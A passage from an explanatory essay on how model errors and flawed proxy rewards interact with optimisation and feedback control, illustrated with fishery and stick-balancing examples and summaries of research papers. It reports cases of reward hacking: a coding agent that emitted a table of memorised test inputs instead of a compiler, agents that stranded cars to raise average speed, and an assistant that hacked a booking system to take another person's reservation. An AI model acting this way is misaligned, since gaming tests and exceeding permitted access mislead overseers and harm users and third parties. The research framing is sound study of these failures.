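| Plan | Predicted proxy score | Real proxy score | Value by the goal |
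|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 9 | −4 |

The manager picks B and achieves 6 with the faulty model, but picks C and achieves −4 with a correct one. Correcting the model removes plan C's model error of −6 but leaves its proxy gap of 13. The correction looks like a success in the manager's own records, because the forecast now matches the catch and the catch is 50% higher.

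Repairing the proxy can also make the outcome worse, because the repaired proxy may rely on a faulty part of the model that the old proxy ignored. Suppose the model predicts catches correctly but is wrong about seabirds. Plan D catches 6 and does not affect the birds. Plan E catches 4 and does 3 units of harm to the birds, but the model predicts that it will benefit them by 5. While the proxy counts only the catch, the manager picks D, which is worth 6. Once the proxy also counts birds, E has a predicted score of 4 + 5 = 9, so the manager picks E, which is actually worth 4 − 3 = 1.

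Both examples depend on errors that offset each other. If 100 options have goal values, proxy gaps and model errors drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the option with the highest predicted score has an average goal value of 1.45. A perfect model raises this to 1.77. Correcting the model becomes dangerous when the model underestimates the options that the proxy overrates. This could easily happen, since a crude model may leave out the tricks that raise the proxy without helping the goal.

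### When knowing more does harm

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a toy problem in which the danger comes entirely from the agent's knowledge of the environment. Each policy leads to one outcome, which is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, but only 1% of outcomes are safe. An agent that knows nothing about the environment picks a policy at random and reaches a safe outcome 90% of the time. An agent with a perfect model can pick any attainable outcome, but if its proxy contains no information about safety, it reaches a safe one only 1% of the time.

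A proxy that contains information about the goal does better. The paper derives a minimum for the information needed to reach a chosen level of safety, which in the toy problem is

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, and D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with the required chance of safety and the other with the 1% chance. For a required chance of 50%, D is 2.3 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, a small file. If one in a trillion is attainable, it needs at least about 290 gigabytes.

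The paper argues that real tasks are far more demanding. Describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem supports the paper's pessimism only if these guesses are roughly right. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but the paper argues that the burden on the designer would still be very large.

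The paper calls its more hopeful result Goldilocks' law. If the best blind policies sometimes differ in real value, then however small the information budget, some proxy within it beats the best blind choice at some limited level of optimisation pressure. The paper interprets limits on optimisation pressure as restricting how much the agent learns about its environment.

Dragan (2024) made a similar argument informally in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. She said that learned goals were already imperfect but did little harm, partly because AI systems could not optimise them well in new situations. She expected serious risks once systems could pursue a goal competently after the horizon or the dynamics had changed.

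### Tests with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse on the true goal when they optimise a flawed proxy. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies and scored them by the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

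| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No fall |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
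| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

In the traffic task that rewarded speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

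The insulin result is a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but other patients would gladly pay more to lower their health risk. Larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, this costs more overall if it takes more than about 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit. Pan and colleagues found that it did cost more.

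Other measures of capability gave similar results. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the COVID task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information about the epidemic, but the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy.

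The COVID testing result is the closest to the three-plan example, since the agent simply had more information. But none of these agents planned with an explicit dynamics model, so the study does not show what happens when someone corrects one. The link is an analogy. A larger network can find and carry out plans that a smaller one would miss, much as a corrected model reveals the value of plan C.

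Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have given a reliable warning, because the correlation was usually positive, both early in training and at the end, even for proxies that later did harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They used the same measure that Tian and colleagues used for suspicious plans. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2% on COVID, which is worse than guessing. Each test included only 10 to 23 policies.

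A later study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as real users would. Models of all strengths passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but even the strongest models still had a gap.

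The gap tended to be larger when the reference program was longer. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between scores on the simple tests and the combined tests as reward hacking. But an honest programmer with limited skill would also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones, so stronger models may do better just because they are better programmers. The tasks also differ from the harmful cases in Pan and colleagues' study, because a program that does everything the developer wants also gets full marks on the visible tests. A capable agent can therefore maximise the proxy without giving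 up any of the goal, whereas in Pan and colleagues' traffic task, the highest average speed required stranding some of the passengers.

### Why the dynamics decide how good a proxy is

Suppose the goal is the yearly catch, and the manager's proxy is the catch plus 5 points for every warm year. If half of all years are warm whatever the manager does, the extra points add an average of 2.5 a year to every policy's score, so the proxy ranks policies the same way the goal does. Now suppose the manager can pipe waste heat from a power station into the bay, which makes nine years in ten warm but reduces the catch from 10 to 9.

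| Policy | Catch (the goal) | Average points for warm years | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Heating | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The proxy now favours the worse policy, although only the dynamics have changed.

In general, a difference between two rewards matters only if some change of policy can shift the occupancy measure (how often a policy takes each action in each state) in a way that affects the two expected returns differently. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both rewards onto the directions in which policies can move the occupancy measure, then measure the angle between the projections. The angle is zero when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

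With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function contains 400 numbers, but the occupancy measures span only 100 × (4 − 1) = 300 dimensions. Two rewards can therefore differ along the other 100 dimensions and still rank all policies the same way. The dynamics determine which dimensions are harmless, so a designer whose model omits the effect of waste heat would calculate an angle of zero and approve the points for warm years.

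### Rewriting a wrong model as a wrong reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Let π be the better policy in reality and π′ the one that the faulty model prefers. Write F(π) for the occupancy measure of π under the true dynamics, as a list of discounted counts. The construction keeps those dynamics and replaces the reward with

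R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

Multiplying these rewards by the counts shows that π′ is worth more than π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts. This sum is positive because the counts differ. A planner with a perfect model and the reward R′ makes the same mistake as a planner with the faulty model and the original reward.

In the three-plan example, the faulty model ranks B above C. If each plan leads once to its own outcome, R′ is 1 for B's outcome, −1 for C's and 0 for A's, so B beats C by 2. The construction guarantees the same ranking under R′ and the model only for this pair. A fourth plan with a value of 8 under the model would score 0 under R′ and rank below B, although it ranks first under the model.

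The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the goal gives 1 point for each day the fleet stays in port and the proxy gives 1 point for each day at sea. The policies "always sail" and "never sail" then have opposite rankings under the two rewards. Their scores depend only on the actions, not on what happens to the fish, so no error in the dynamics model could cause this reversal.

The same paper corrects a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which stated that for any finite list of policies there is a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the goal. The theorem fails when all the occupancy measures lie on one line, as they do for any two policies. Unless a proxy ranks the two policies equally, it must either match the goal's ranking or reverse it.

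Because of this construction, an observer also cannot tell from one bad choice whether the planner had a wrong model or a wrong reward. Anyone inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward that would explain observed behaviour. The observer needs a dynamics model to do this, because explaining an action requires estimating what it was likely to achieve.

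For example, a skipper fishes a near ground that yields 6 tonnes a trip, although a far ground yields 8 when the boat can reach it. Storms force the boat to turn back from the far ground half the time, so trips there average only 4. An observer who doesn't know about the storms thinks the skipper is giving up 2 tonnes a trip, and infers that the skipper dislikes the far ground by at least that much. If the skipper then gets a boat that can sail in any weather, the far ground becomes the better choice by 2 tonnes, but it is still no better than the near one under the inferred goal.

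The observer's error about the dynamics has caused an error about the goal. Learning about the storms later would not correct the inferred goal unless the observer also redid the inference. Watching more trips under the old assumption would only make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

An observer with a perfect model can also misjudge what a person wants if that person's model is faulty. The fishery manager had an effective horizon of 20 years but set a quota of 125 kilotonnes because of a wrong growth rate. An observer who assumed that the manager knew the true rate would conclude that the manager's horizon was less than about 14 years. An assistant acting on this conclusion would help the manager deplete the fish stock faster, which the manager never wanted.

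Feedback can mislead in the same way when people do not know how a result was achieved. Dragan gives the example of an assistant that must book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves, so the assistant learns that hacking the system was good. Dragan recommends that a system stay uncertain about the reward, but she notes that systematically biased feedback would still lead it to the wrong goal.

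### Asking which outcome is more realistic

Developers can also show people two imagined outcomes from a world model and ask which they prefer. If the model is wrong, this can reward impossible events. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined path reaches the exit in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while a possible path takes 7. Someone judging success at the task may prefer the shorter path and so reinforce the model's mistake, whereas someone judging realism would reject it.

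Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask which path is more realistic and use the answers to train the dynamics model itself. If the model gives the two paths probabilities L₁ and L₂, the method predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

L₁/(L₁ + L₂)

Suppose the paths differ in one step, where the agent either passes through a wall or stops at it. The model gives passing through a probability of 0.8 and stopping a probability of 0.2, so the method predicts only a 20% chance that the person will choose the path that stops. When the person chooses that path, training raises the model's probability of stopping at walls.

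One comparison carries little information about a whole dynamics model. In small puzzle games, a model trained on comparisons needed about a million of them to reach errors similar to or lower than those of a model trained on 1,000 observed steps. A program with access to the true dynamics made these comparisons, so training with fallible human judges could require more.

RENEW reduces the effort required by collecting comparisons in situations where several versions of the model disagree. In one test, the researchers trained models on 500 observed steps per version and then corrected them with 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of steps that the models predicted correctly.

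| Maze size | Before correction | Situations chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW clearly outperforms random choice in the two smaller mazes, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the two larger ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 comparisons about random situations made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

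These tests measured the models' accuracy and uncertainty, not the real results of planning with them. A planner could still find some of the 3% to 6% of steps that remain wrong. The method also targets only obvious violations of physics. People can see that walls are solid, but a fish stock growing at 50% a year looks as realistic as one growing at 40%.

### The best predictor may not be the best controller

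Developers usually train a dynamics model to predict accurately, and then use it to choose actions. *Objective mismatch* is the difference between these two aims. Suppose the fishery's true growth rate is 0.4, but one manager estimates it at 0.5 and another at 0.28. The higher estimate is slightly more accurate. Each manager sets a fixed quota at the largest catch that looks sustainable.

| Estimated growth rate | Error | Quota | Value of the catch, γ = 0.99 | Value of the catch, γ = 0.95 | Value by the goal, γ = 0.95 |
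|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 125 | 2,480 | 1,691 | 1,044 |
| 0.28 | 0.12 | 70 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the less accurate estimate leads to a catch worth nearly three times as much, because an overestimate destroys the stock while an underestimate only leaves fish in the sea. An ordinary measure of prediction error counts both kinds of mistake equally.

At 0.95, the higher estimate gives the more valuable catch, but the lower one better serves the community's goal, which includes avoiding the loss of the stock. A developer who compared the two models using the proxy would therefore choose the one that does more harm.

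One response to objective mismatch is to judge a model by the values it produces rather than by its predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* links its approach to the *value equivalence principle*. Under this principle, two models are equivalent if a planner gets the same results from both when it calculates a state's value from that state's reward and the value of the states that follow. A model judged this way can ignore details that do not affect value, such as the colour of the boats.

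But a model built to get the proxy's values right can ignore anything the proxy leaves out. If the proxy counts only fish, the model need not predict what happens to the seabirds unless they affect the catch. The manager would then get no warning of harm to the birds, and the model would be a poor guide if someone later added them to the proxy.

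## When feedback corrects model error and when it causes instability

Someone heating a house can calculate how much power it needs and set the heater once. This is *open-loop* control, and any mistake in the calculation leaves the house too hot or too cold. In *closed-loop* control, or feedback, a thermostat keeps adjusting the heater in response to the measured temperature, so it can partly correct a mistake that nobody has identified.

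### Loop gain

Suppose the heater warms the house by G degrees for each unit of power, and the thermostat supplies C units of power for each degree by which the house falls short of its setting r. If y is how much warmer the house is than the air outside, then y = GC(r − y). The product L = GC is the *loop gain*. Solving for y gives

y = r × L/(1 + L)

With a loop gain of 9, the house reaches 90% of the setting, so an owner who wants it 20 degrees warmer than outside sets r to 22.2. If the heater responds 20% more strongly than the owner's model predicts, open-loop control would make the house 24 degrees warmer than outside. With feedback, L becomes 10.8 and the house is 22.2 × 10.8/11.8 = 20.3 degrees warmer. The temperature difference rises by 1.7% instead of 20% because the thermostat reduces the heater's power as the house warms.

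The factor 1/(1 + L), called the *sensitivity* S, scales the effects of disturbances as well as those of small errors in G. At a loop gain of 9, an open window that would cool the house by 5 degrees without feedback cools it by 0.5. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists the ability to make good systems from bad components among the benefits of feedback. The two drawbacks it lists are that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system.

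### A catch rule that follows the stock

The fishery manager who overestimated the growth rate r set a fixed quota that wiped out the stock in 22 years. The same wrong estimate does much less harm when the rule adjusts the catch to the size of the stock. Under logistic growth, the largest sustainable catch comes from taking a fraction r/2 of the stock each year. The manager believes r is 0.5 and so takes 25%, although the best share is 20%.

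The stock settles where its growth equals the catch:

0.4N(1 − N/1,000) = 0.25N

This gives N = 375 kilotonnes and a catch of 0.25 × 375 = 94 kilotonnes a year, or 94% of the best sustainable catch. The table shows what happens to a previously unfished stock.

| Year | Stock by the manager's model | Real stock | Predicted catch per year | Real catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
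| 5 | 584 | 532 | 146 | 133 |
| 10 | 521 | 436 | 130 | 109 |
| 20 | 502 | 387 | 125 | 97 |
| Long run | 500 | 375 | 125 | 94 |

The stock survives because the catch falls as the fish become scarcer. The rule would destroy the stock only if the manager believed that r was at least 0.8, twice its real value, because the share taken would then be at least the true growth rate of 40%. A fixed quota based on the maximum sustainable yield destroys the stock after any overestimate of that yield.

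The manager can also detect the mistake from the catch, which was not possible under the fixed quota, because the catch is 16% below the forecast by year 10. Once the stock has settled at 375, r(1 − 0.375) must equal 0.25, so the manager can calculate that the true rate r is 0.4. Taking 20% from then on lets the stock recover to 500 and raises the catch to 100.

This rule is harder to apply than a quota because someone has to measure the stock every year and the fleet has to accept a smaller catch when the stock shrinks.

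### Acting as if the estimate were true

The manager calculated the share from a single estimate of r and ignored the chance that it was wrong. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. If the estimate is too high or too low by a fraction e, the share is r(1 + e)/2, and the lasting catch is

(rK/4)(1 − e²)

An error of 25% reduces the catch by 6.25%, and an error of 10% reduces it by only 1%. The loss grows with the square of the error because the catch is nearly flat around its peak, so a slightly wrong share gives almost the same catch as the right one.

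Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove a similar result for linear-quadratic control problems. In these problems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. The best action is then a fixed multiple of the state. If the errors in the estimated dynamics are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε².

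The proof has two main steps: an error of size ε in the dynamics changes the chosen multiple by an amount proportional to ε, and the extra cost is proportional to the square of that change. Estimation error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so 100 times as much data cuts the error to a tenth and the extra cost to a hundredth.

Balancing a stick on one hand illustrates the result. Let x be the stick's lean, and suppose that it grows by 20% in each short time step unless the hand corrects it:

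x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t)

Here u is the correction and b is how strongly it acts. A controller that assumes b = 1 sets u = −1.2x to cancel the lean in one step. What remains is the old lean multiplied by 1.2 − 1.2b. If random nudges also disturb the stick, the average squared lean is 1.5% above the minimum when b is really 1.1, 6.1% above it when b is 1.2 and 15% above it when b is 1.3. Doubling the error from 10% to 20% roughly quadruples the loss, as in the theorem. (The theorem also requires a cost on corrections, which this example leaves out.)

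Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier controller that Dean and colleagues designed to allow for model error. The guarantee for that controller is weaker when the model is good, because the gap between its performance and the optimum shrinks only in proportion to ε. But the guarantee holds for larger model errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that allowing for model error matters when uncertainty is moderate, and experiments by Dean and colleagues showed the same pattern.

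How small ε must be depends on the system. If an action has a true effect of only 0.01, an estimation error of 0.01 can make it appear to have no effect, which leaves no basis for designing a controller around it.

### Replanning

Nonlinear problems rarely have such a simple optimal rule, but a planner can still use feedback by replanning after it carries out part of a plan.

Suppose a skipper sails for a harbour 100 km away at 10 km an hour and doesn't know about a current that pushes the boat sideways at 1 km an hour. On a fixed heading, the boat ends up 10 km from the harbour. If the skipper takes a new bearing every hour and steers for the harbour, only the last hour's drift goes uncorrected, so the boat misses by about 1 km. With a new bearing every six minutes, it misses by about 100 metres, even though the skipper still doesn't know about the current.

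*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-rotor drone that updates its path, flight controls and map at different rates. A planner produces a new path about 10 times a second. A flight controller keeps the drone on that path by making corrections about 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. Updating the three-dimensional map takes more computing, so it happens only about twice a second.

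Replanning cannot undo an irreversible step. If the skipper's chart leaves out a rock, the next bearing comes too late to avoid it. Every new plan also uses the same faulty model, so a planner that exploits an error may exploit it again each time it replans. In the camera-based tests described earlier, replanning nearly made up for this on one task but not on another.

### Refitting the model where the policy goes

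A designer can correct the model's errors with new data instead of working around them. The data must come from the situations that the planner's choices lead to, which may differ from those the model was first fitted to.

The best-known remedy comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. A program trained only on an expert driving in the middle of the road has no examples of recovering from the edge, so one small mistake can lead to larger ones. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the learner follows its current policy while the expert records what the learner should have done in each state it reached. The learner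 then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to dynamics models, where the real system takes the place of the expert. In each round:

1. Half of the new observations come from running the current policy, and half from a fixed exploration scheme, such as an expert's flights with some random variation.
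2. The designer refits the model to all the observations so far.
3. A planner computes a new policy from the refitted model.

If the model underestimates the penalty for a rarely visited situation, the planner tends to choose actions that lead there. Running the policy then produces data on what actually happens in that situation, and the next model has to fit that data.

Their bounds on the loss relative to some good policy show how much repeated refitting helps. The bounds use, for a given policy, the largest ratio between how often it visits any state-action pair and how often the exploration scheme samples that pair. If the designer fits the model only once, the bound is proportional to the average of this ratio for the good policy and for the policy the planner chose. If these ratios are 2 and 1,000, because the chosen policy spends its time in situations that exploration rarely reached,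 the average is 501. With repeated refitting, the bound includes only the good policy's ratio of 2. Both bounds also grow with the model's error on its own training data and with roughly the square of the effective horizon.

The guarantee doesn't require any candidate model to be exactly right, but one of them must fit the combined data well. If none does, the method may find no good policy, but the designer can at least see from the large training error that a richer kind of model is worth trying. A model fitted only once can have a small training error and still produce a bad policy.

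Ross and Bagnell compared refitting a model repeatedly with fitting it once, using a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In two hovering tests, repeated refitting gave good results with all three exploration schemes they tried, while fitting once worked with only one scheme in each test. In one of them, the controls acted after a delay that no model they considered could represent. An earlier method that refitted the model but used expert data only at the start improved for a while and then stopped improving, which they attribute to a lack of exploration. All the tests were in simulation; on a real helicopter, collecting data with a bad early policy could cause a crash.

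Refitting improves what the designer knows about the current policy more than what he or she knows about the next one. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a bound:

real improvement ≥ predicted improvement − model error for the new policy − model error for the current policy

Both model errors are counted as positive here, whichever direction the model is wrong in. One way to reduce the error for the current policy is to start from a recorded real outcome and use the model only to predict how a different action or state would change it. Suppose a fish stock of 500 kilotonnes grew by 100 last year and the fleet caught 100, so the stock stayed at 500. The manager's model had predicted 525. If the catch is raised to 110, the model's forecast falls by 10, to 515. The manager subtracts that 10 from the real 500 and gets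 490, which is correct.

The correction is less accurate further from the recorded case. For a stock of 200 and a catch of 100, it predicts 155 when the true figure is 164, which is still closer than the uncorrected model's prediction of 180. With enough real data, the method removes the error for the current policy. Error remains for new policies, and a planner that compares many of them tends to choose one that the error makes look better than it is.

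### When the correction overshoots

All these methods assume that a correction brings the system closer to its target. The controller balancing the stick multiplies the lean by 1.2 − 1.2b at each step, so the lean shrinks only if b is between 0.17 and 1.83. At b = 1.3 the multiplier is −0.36, and the lean changes sides each time but soon disappears. At b = 1.8 the multiplier is −0.96, and random nudges make the average squared lean nearly 13 times its minimum. At b = 1.9 the multiplier is −1.08, so each swing is 8% larger than the last and the lean grows about tenfold in 30 steps.

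The controller measures the lean perfectly and always pushes in the right direction, but too hard. A gentler controller, u = −0.7x, would leave half the lean after each step if b were 1, but it stays stable for any b between 0.29 and 3.14.

Feedback can also fail with a perfect model, because the size of each correction is limited. Suppose b is 1 and the hand can correct the lean by at most 1 unit per step. A lean of more than 5 then grows by more than 1 unit per step, so the stick falls despite the correction. Stein (2003), in an article based on a 1989 lecture to control engineers, states the general fact that feedback makes an unstable system only locally stable.

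An uncorrected stick would fall anyway, but delayed feedback can also destabilise a system that was stable without it. Suppose a shower is 1 degree too hot and would stay that way if nobody touched the tap. At every step, the person turns the tap by exactly enough to cancel the error they feel, which would be right if the water responded at once. The table shows the error in degrees.

| Step | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
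|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

If each turn of the tap tries to correct the full error, the temperature swings for ever with one step of delay, and the swings grow with two. This happens because the person keeps correcting an error that earlier turns have already dealt with. The swings die out if each turn corrects less than 100% of the error with one step of delay, less than 62% with two steps and less than 28% with five. A controller therefore has to act more slowly to stay stable when the delay is longer.

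### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Engineers measure how close a loop is to instability by its *margins*. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is the amount of extra lag that would make it unstable. The stick controller has an upward gain margin of 1.83. Grauer writes in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that flight control systems typically need to tolerate a halving or doubling of the gain, and 45 degrees of lag.

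By the 1970s, engineers knew that optimal linear-quadratic controllers always meet this standard if they adjust continuously and can measure the whole state. They remain stable as long as the gain is at least half the modelled value. In practice, a controller usually has only a few noisy measurements and must estimate the state from them. The optimal controller then applies the same rule to the estimate from a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the state from the model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. Engineers hoped that this combination would also have guaranteed margins.

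Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with an abstract that reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables and one measurement. Let m be the real strength of the control action divided by its modelled strength, q the weight that the designer puts on performance relative to effort, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The loop is unstable if

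m > 1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

If q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, so the loop becomes unstable when the action is more than 1% stronger than modelled. Even if q and σ are close to zero, the limit is only about 6%. Raising q to get better performance reduces this margin, so the controller tolerates less model error.

The wrong modelled gain makes the controller push harder than it should. It also makes the filter misjudge the state, because the filter uses that gain to predict the effect of each push.

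The theorem of Mania and colleagues also covers optimal controllers of this kind, and it is consistent with Doyle's result. They prove that each system tolerates some small model error, up to a limit that depends on the system. Doyle shows that this limit can be arbitrarily small, so there is no amount of error that every optimal controller can withstand.

The counterexample doesn't imply that such controllers usually fail. A designer who assumes a different, much larger disturbance can get comfortable margins for the same system. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, and told designers to check the margins of every design.

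### Bode's conservation law

A better design method cannot remove every limit. Disturbances can be slow, like a change in the weather, or fast, like a gust of wind, and the sensitivity S differs between them. At a frequency where S is 0.1, feedback reduces a disturbance to a tenth. At a frequency where S is 2, feedback doubles it. Hendrik Bode found that, for any stable loop in which the response fades quickly enough at high frequencies,

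∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts)

The integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards. If nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so the benefit of feedback at some frequencies must be balanced by harm at others. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

Suppose a loop reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). This contributes ln 0.1 = −2.3 to the integral, so the other frequencies must contribute +2.3. If the designer can spread this evenly from 1 to 10 radians per second, feedback amplifies disturbances in that range by only 29%. If the whole +2.3 must fit between 1 and 2 radians per second, feedback amplifies disturbances in that range tenfold.

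A controller cannot make the harm negligible by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. Stein explains that this would require the real system to match the model very precisely at those frequencies, but every physical system departs from its model above some frequency, for example because parts bend or motors lag. He calls this limit the *available bandwidth*. It depends on the hardware, and no choice of controller can raise it.

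For an unstable system, the peak of S must be at least about exp(πp/Ω), where p is the growth rate of the instability and Ω is the available bandwidth. For a stick with its weight at the top, p is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The following figures use Stein's estimate that a person can control movements of up to about 2 cycles a second. The last column shows the upward gain margin that such a peak guarantees, calculated with a formula that Grauer gives.

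| Length of stick | Growth rate per second | Smallest possible peak of S | Guaranteed gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.84 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.49 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.26 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 | 1.09 |

This is why short sticks are hard to balance. With a 10 cm stick, even the best controller with human reaction time could fail if its pushes were about 9% too strong.

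The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Its instability grew at a rate of about 6 per second. Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and calculated that S would have to peak at about 1.7, which is too high to guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees. That guarantee requires a peak below about 1.3. Several design teams had argued for years over who was failing to meet the required margins, and Stein thought this short calculation would have prevented the argument. The two X-29s eventually made 374 test flights under relaxed requirements.

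Grauer, a NASA engineer, later checked Stein's figures against detailed models of the X-29. He confirmed the general conclusion but found that Stein was wrong to attribute the limit of 40 radians per second mainly to bending of the airframe, which began at about 70. Putting 70 into Stein's formula lowers the peak to about 1.4, which is still too high to guarantee the required margin.

### Controllers that tune themselves

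An *adaptive* controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, but this may not correct a wrong model before harm is done. By about 1980, engineers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the real system was no more complicated than the controller's model allowed. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, working with Stein and others, showed in simulations that such controllers could become unstable when this assumption failed.

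Their example combined a slow process that the controller's model could represent and a fast, well-damped one that it could not. Suppose that a controller pushes back against any deviation with a strength k. With only the slow process, described by 2/(s + 1) in engineers' notation, the loop is stable for every positive k. The fast process adds a factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), and the behaviour of the loop then depends on the equation

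s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

A standard test shows that the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, so k must be below about 17.

The simplest adaptive rule raises k at a rate proportional to the squared deviation. If the deviation dies away, k stops rising. But a small, persistent disturbance, such as the hum of a motor, keeps the deviation above zero, so k keeps rising until it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable. In Rohrs's simulations, the settings of several published controllers drifted in this way. The system could behave well for a long time and then fail suddenly, much like the fishery under its fixed quota.

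Later adaptive controllers often stop adjusting when the deviation is small enough to be noise, or keep pulling their settings back towards safe values. Both precautions give up some accuracy. In the helicopter tests, the models also could not represent the delay, yet refitting worked. That method kept collecting exploration data and fitted each model to everything observed so far. But this was an experiment on one simulator, and no theorem guarantees a good policy when every available model fits badly.

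### What feedback cannot repair

Feedback compares the target with the sensor's reading, so it also reproduces the sensor's errors. If the thermometer in the house reads 2 degrees too high, the house ends up 1.8 degrees colder than it should be at a loop gain of 9, and 1.98 degrees colder at a loop gain of 99. At loop gain L, the loop passes on a share T = L/(1 + L) of the sensor's error and a share S = 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance. The two shares add up to 1, so a stronger loop suppresses more of the model error but follows the sensor's bias more closely.

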